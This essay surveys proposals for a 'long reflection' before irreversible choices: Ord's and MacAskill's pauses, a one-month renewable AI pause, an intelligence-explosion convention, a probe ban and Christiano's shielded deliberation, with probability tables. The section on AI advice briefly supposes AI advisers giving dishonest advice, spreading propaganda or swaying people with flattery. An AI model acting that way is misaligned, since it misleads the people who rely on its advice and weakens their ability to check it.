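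The table compares these designs with three others: a narrow ban on sending self-copying probes to the stars, an international convention at the start of an intelligence explosion, and Christiano's idea of shielding deliberation from competition instead of stopping the competition.

| Design | What starts it | What it forbids | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's long reflection | Existential risk becomes low and stays low | Radical, irreversible steps | No formal body | Enough confidence about each step |
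| Ban on probes | A treaty | Launching self-copying machines to other stars | The treaty's members | A date or a vote |
| One-month pause | The leading country, as an intelligence explosion begins | Frontier AI development | The leading country | Expiry, unless leaders renew it |
| Convention | Experts judge that AI has crossed a threshold | Frontier AI development for a month | Probably the United States, with advice from others | The end of the month, unless extended |
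| Shielded deliberation | Reliable AI and secure property | Interfering with other people's deliberation | Each group for itself | Each group stops when it is ready |

### A world that stands still

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, points out that irreversible change is common. Many small choices, by people who influence one another, can add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Cars, for example, reshaped most of the world's cities in less than a century without anyone voting on it. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to supervise ordinary life everywhere. That would take far more power than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such an authority would amount to a "world government".

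He also worries that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion might come to think of it as the proper way to live. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Suppose ten blocs control the reflection, and each independently has a 1% chance per century of becoming permanently unwilling to end it. If all ten must agree to end it, the chance that they still could after 1,000 years is 37%. If seven votes are enough, the chance is 99%. But after the 10,000 years that MacAskill first proposed, the chance is about 3% even with the seven-vote rule.

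In the online discussion of Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading through the galaxy.

This answers much of the objection. But in *The Precipice*, which Hanson quotes at length, Ord's examples of potentially irreversible steps also include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt new biological forms. Parents and clinics could make such changes one at a time in any country, so preventing them would require something closer to the supervision Hanson describes.

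A ban on launching self-copying probes would be much easier to enforce. At 80% of the speed of light, the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined would carry about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. A one-gigawatt power station would take three weeks to produce that much, and launching the rockets needed to slow the probe down would take more energy still. Inspectors could look for launchers on this scale without interfering in family life.

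A narrow ban also protects less. The gradual changes that Hanson describes would continue, so the people who finally decided about space might have values that few people at the start would have chosen. Ord is not very worried about this, because he sees the reflection as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved moral views over the past three thousand years. He would remove traps where that process could get stuck, but he is wary of giving it a formal structure, which might itself be a trap.

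Andrew Kao, in a short note on the EA Forum, suggests reflecting on the way to the stars, since travellers may spend thousands or millions of years in transit. This would avoid holding anyone back. But the launch is one of the steps that the long reflection was supposed to postpone, and travellers heading in different directions could reach opposite conclusions with no practical way to settle the disagreement.

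### Whether safety can come first

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first making the choices it meant to postpone. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either might be very hard to undo. MacAskill has suggested that people with enhanced intellects might do some of the reflecting, but whether to enhance people is one of the questions they would have to answer. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection says that if such trade-offs are unavoidable, it may not make sense to divide the future into a stage for achieving safety and a later stage for reflection.

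Ord now calls the strict order a simplification but still thinks it is roughly right. He compares it to putting out the current fires and building good fire defences before settling down to think.

Some safety measures also close off fewer options than others. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction if it does nothing, and that a future with its options still open is worth 1. A single dominant power would cut the risk to 2%, but would have a 25% chance of locking in a future worth only 0.2. A set of treaties would cut the risk to 8%, with a 5% chance of the same lock-in. Doing nothing is worth 0.80, the dominant power 0.78 and the treaties 0.88, so the option with the lowest risk of extinction is the worst of the three. Stocker could reply that nobody knows these numbers in advance and that governments may not be able to agree on the treaties.

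If some lock-in is unavoidable, MacAskill recommends in *What We Owe the Future* pushing for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory rather than narrow and unreflective. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes this recommendation and criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to individual conscience. It also objects that the needs and views of people alive today count for very little in his overall view.

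Stocker similarly objects that the 500 generations living through a 10,000-year reflection would have to make sacrifices for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. People who lived long enough to see it end might be more willing to wait, but he thinks extending life that far is another choice the reflection would have to consider.

How much those generations would give up depends largely on whether the delay covers superintelligent AI. Ord says he always imagined the reflection happening before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. But in a 2018 interview that Stocker quotes, MacAskill described a civilization with "vast intelligence" compared with today's, which suggests he did not.

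Dai doubts more time would be enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realize how bad they are, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate. He therefore proposes a "long self-correction", in which humanity would work on these flaws before building extremely powerful technologies. Unlike Ord, who puts security first, Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has largely finished correcting itself, because overconfident people might end the process early or let it go wrong.

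Ord sees Dai's proposal as part of the same project, which he thinks should also include learning the scientific limits of what humanity can achieve. But they disagree about the order. If Dai is right, humanity will have to start reflecting before it is safe, and the early part of the reflection will be dangerous however well governments have dealt with other risks.

### Thinking without pressure

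A society that stopped competing might also reason less well. Armies that misunderstand the world lose battles, and firms that misunderstand their customers go bankrupt. These pressures reward habits that moral insight needs, such as accepting an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence supports it, even though they don't reward moral insight directly. Without them, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable to believe or because people punish anyone who doubts them. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense and might use moral arguments mainly to claim a larger share.

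This objection is strongest against a complete standstill, which Ord doesn't want. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests keeping some useful pressure through a wide variety of cultures with fairly free migration between them, because people's choice of where to live is some evidence about which societies are better. But migrants might also be attracted to a country that lived at its neighbours' expense. MacAskill also wants to stop any one culture from becoming powerful enough to conquer the rest, and suggests this might require limits on countries' populations. The most attractive countries might then have to turn people away.

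Dai worries that human deliberation has progressed this far only because competition removed groups that went wrong. In the discussion of his *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano replies that he sees little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. The more optimistic view is that competition usefully weeds out the few groups that fail, while the pessimistic view is that almost every group would fail without it.

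Having many separate communities would help even on the pessimistic view, but perhaps not enough. If each of a hundred communities independently had a 95% chance of getting stuck, at least one would almost certainly avoid it. That community might grow until others copied it in a competitive world, but in a static world it would remain one of a hundred and could lose every vote.

One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that humanity should take small steps and deliberate after seeing the results of each. It could start with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The reader also considers using the values of people in 2026 as a permanent check on later values, but admits that the idea needs work, because earlier civilizations that did the same with their own values might have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

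### Rules for stopping

Ord thinks the reflection would ideally take thousands of years, and could take up to millions before humanity started to lose an appreciable fraction of the future. Stocker asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Without a stopping rule, they might continue by default.

The simplest rule is to end the delay on a fixed date. This would prevent a small group from prolonging the reflection forever, but nobody can know in advance how long the questions will take to answer. Rivals would also know when the race would resume and could spend the delay preparing, as in the nuclear test moratorium. Whoever had the most launchers ready on the first permitted day could claim the most stars. To prevent this, the rule would have to restrict preparations as well, or rivals would have to settle who gets what before the delay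 ended.

Under another rule, the reflection would continue for as long as people were still changing their minds. When it ended could depend heavily on how those changes were measured. Suppose half the population favours constitution A and half favours B, and 5% of each side switches every decade. The totals never change, so a survey of overall opinion would suggest that the debate was over, but a survey that followed individuals would show people still switching, and the reflection would never end.

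Opinion could also settle because people are afraid to disagree. A better test might be to present arguments discovered in the past fifty years to people who had never heard them and who began with different values. If few of them changed their minds, further study would probably have little effect, though an important discovery could still come later.

The parties could also decide at the start what to do if they never reached agreement, such as dividing the stars in fixed proportions or holding a vote under set rules. This could make defection less tempting. Suppose three blocs have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning a race that would destroy a fifth of the resources. By racing, they can expect 40%, 24% and 16% of the original total. All three would do better if the fallback guaranteed them 50%, 30% and 20%.

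But the fallback would affect every negotiation before it. A bloc that would get half the stars if the talks failed could refuse to accept less, however good the moral case for a different division. If the shares depended on population, each bloc would also have a reason to create as many people or digital minds as it could.

### One month at a time

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes starting with a much shorter delay, in which the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month as an intelligence explosion begins. Its leaders might then decide they needed another month, and later a few more. He thinks a country could do this alone without losing its lead. He also thinks its leaders would know much more by then, and have better AI advice, than anyone who tried to fix the length of the pause today.

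If leaders have a 95% chance of renewing the pause each month, it has a 54% chance of lasting a year and a 5% chance of lasting five years. But if the chance of refusal starts at 5% and halves each month, the pause has about a 90% chance of continuing indefinitely. The same arithmetic applies to rulers who achieve lock-in escape velocity. The table adds two cases. In one, the chance of refusal never falls below 0.5%, because an election or an attack could always end the pause. In the other, the chance of refusal rises by one percentage point a month.

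| Monthly decisions survived | Refusal stays at 5% | Refusal halves each time | Refusal halves, but never falls below 0.5% | Refusal rises by 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 91% | 91% | 83% |
| 12 | 54% | 90% | 87% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 90% | 69% | almost 0 |
| 1,200 | almost 0 | 90% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

A long pause is therefore likely only if reflection makes further reflection more likely. MacAskill thinks it might, since people who reflect a little could realize how much they have left to consider. But a reader of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* on the EA Forum points out that while rulers can keep wanting power, people who pause to think may change what they want. It isn't clear why they should want ever more time.

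Enthusiasm for renewing the pause may also fall each month. The first month might settle the easiest questions, leaving harder ones on which progress is slow. If rivals don't pause, a country with a six-month lead loses a month of it at every renewal, which would put it in the last column of the table.

Longer renewals would make the pause more likely to last, even if leaders were no more willing to renew it. Suppose the first term is one month, each renewal has a 95% chance, and each new term is twice as long as the one before. The pause would then have a 77% chance of passing five years, because leaders would have to renew it only five times. With ten renewals, it would have a 60% chance of lasting about 170 years. These figures assume that no one breaks the pause before a term ends, which is harder to ensure over eighty years than over a month.

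MacAskill also imagines a global constitutional convention, held once people have built aligned, human-level AI. Representatives of every country would have one month to write a constitution, covering matters such as the ownership of space and the rights of AI systems. If they weren't ready, they could adopt a temporary one for a year and then negotiate again. The EA Forum reader objects that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, might gradually lead to lock-in. The danger would be smaller if people could still argue for any change under each temporary constitution, and if no one could use that time to become too powerful to remove.

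Another reader warns that people who favour rapid AI development may see a renewable one-month pause as a slippery slope and refuse even the first month. The reader thinks supporters should be open about hoping for a longer pause. Hiding that hope might not work anyway, since MacAskill has already published the plan.

### A convention before the intelligence explosion

MacAskill gives a more detailed plan in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note Forethought published in January 2026. He describes it as work in progress that he doesn't plan to take further. A panel of leading experts would draw on AI benchmarks, investment and other economic data to decide when AI had crossed a threshold marking the start of the intelligence explosion. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month at that point and host a convention.

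Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing AI models. Delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and resources in space. They would also consider how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and how to give people economic power once their labour was obsolete. MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, to keep the plan politically feasible. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, and says Americans wrote almost all of its charter.

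A month would be very short for all this. Delegates took about four months to write the American constitution and nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea. MacAskill expects that planning the convention would encourage people to do much of the work beforehand, and that delegates could extend the convention. They might also agree to delay particular steps, such as claiming resources in space, so that AI development could resume while those choices remained open.

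The threshold has to come late enough for politicians to take the intelligence explosion seriously, but early enough that rivals can still threaten the leader and AI is not yet close to taking over. MacAskill thinks the plan would work best if the transition took several months or a few years. If the transition took days, the delegates might arrive too late, although governments could schedule the pause to begin as soon as the panel announced its decision. The plan could also fail if the leader was only a few months ahead.

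The American promise has the same weakness as Anthropic's old pledge to pause. It would be easy to make years in advance, but the United States would have to keep it just when it might be about to gain a decisive advantage. MacAskill replies that a pause would reduce the danger of theft or pre-emptive attack, and that political leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own positions. AI researchers could also agree to stop work unless the government kept its promise. So far the American government has made no such promise.

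Even if the delegates agreed, the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill suggests that it might honor them anyway, or that the convention could require further AI development to take place in an international project. A reader objects that some governments might make generous promises because they don't expect an intelligence explosion and think they will never have to keep them. That could make it easier to get the treaties signed, but harder to enforce them.

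MacAskill considers immediate regulation the most compelling alternative. It would not depend on a single month or on experts recognizing the right moment, but it would give up the better information and AI advice that he expects to be available later. Governments could settle simple questions now and leave the ones that depend on how AI develops to the convention.

### Deliberating while AI systems compete

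Christiano proposes to protect deliberation without stopping competition. People would delegate making money and, if necessary, fighting wars to AI systems that kept them safe. They could then take as long as they liked to think, and later tell the AI systems how to use the resources those systems had gained. A pause is a special case of separating deliberation from competition, in which people finish deliberating before they compete.

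This would require AI that reliably does what its owners want and is as competitive as less trustworthy AI. Even a small disadvantage would compound. Suppose Alice's resources grow by 10% a year and Bob's by 9%, because he uses a more cautious system. If they start with equal resources, Bob has 39% of the combined total after 50 years and about 1% after 500.

An early settlement could prevent this. Christiano's typical example is a world with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone, in which people don't have to keep winning to hold on to what they have. But Alice and Bob may negotiate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly. By the time they are ready to agree, one of the two people may be far more powerful than the other and have little reason to share.

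He suggests some unusual ways around this problem. Alice and Bob could agree not to find out who was winning until they had settled on terms. Or the winner could later divide the resources according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to if neither had known the result. Both methods would need a reliable way to stop the winner from looking, or from changing the prediction.

Persuasion is harder to separate from competition, because people deliberate partly by talking to one another and could use the same conversations to manipulate. Two people could think apart for a long time, but they might not trust each other when they met again. Christiano doesn't have a clean solution. He also finds it somewhat frightening to give up competition as a check on bad thinking, since people with secure resources could keep them no matter how foolish they became.

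Under Christiano's approach, people would give up less than they would under a pause, and they wouldn't all have to finish thinking at the same time. But the settlement might have to last until the slowest group finishes deliberating. If the original division was unjust, the people who benefited from it would have the most resources to defend it.

### Advice from AI

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill thinks a responsible constitution might take thousands of years if the people deciding did all the reflecting themselves, but perhaps only months if they deferred to AI advisers. A short reflection would give rivals less time to defect and would be much easier on the people living through it.

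Stocker considers an extreme version. All the thinking that humans have ever done may amount to about 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all of it in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build the computer first, and they could make a disastrous choice before finishing it. Stocker also doubts that philosophy is mainly a matter of computation. Philosophers draw on the societies they live in, and the same circumstances that produce their errors may produce their insights.

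Faster research also doesn't make people agree faster. In the earlier example of a world convention, careful study took 25 years and persuading the delegates took another ten. An AI system that worked a thousand times as fast could finish the study in nine days, but the delegates would still need ten years unless they trusted it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman says that even if AI systems could give very good advice, society might need to do a lot of work before it could verify claims that the advice was honest. Its ability to do so would also have to grow faster than AI propaganda. People can check a weather forecast against the weather, but they have no similar way to check advice about who should own the stars. An AI adviser with an excellent record in medicine or economics might still have learned its makers' moral opinions.

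Rival countries could build their own AI advisers and compare their recommendations. If an American system and a Chinese one agreed, more people might accept the advice than if it came from either alone. But the two systems might make the same errors because they were trained on similar data, and if the systems disagreed, each government would probably believe its own.

Dai chose his list of human flaws partly because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance. One is that people are easily swayed by flattery and by philosophical arguments that merely sound plausible, and a bad adviser could use both. Ord prefers narrower, safer tools modelled on Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica. People can check much of what such tools produce, but they would still have to do most of the moral thinking themselves, so reflection would take longer.

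Governments might try to restrict AI's dangerous abilities and keep its helpful ones. In another of MacAskill's proposals, as summarized by Forethought, an international project would limit AI's ability to do AI research but encourage its use in forecasting and ethical deliberation. He isn't sure that this is technically feasible. A system that can find flaws in a long moral argument may also be good at finding flaws in an AI system's design.

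If AI will eventually give good advice, it makes sense to leave some questions until it can. *Which questions can't we punt* recommends that AI strategy researchers concentrate on decisions people have to make before then, even if later questions matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that people can't always leave the challenges of advanced AI to future AI systems. The terms of a pause may be one decision that can't wait, because by the time AI can give trustworthy advice about them, the leading country may no longer need anyone else's agreement.
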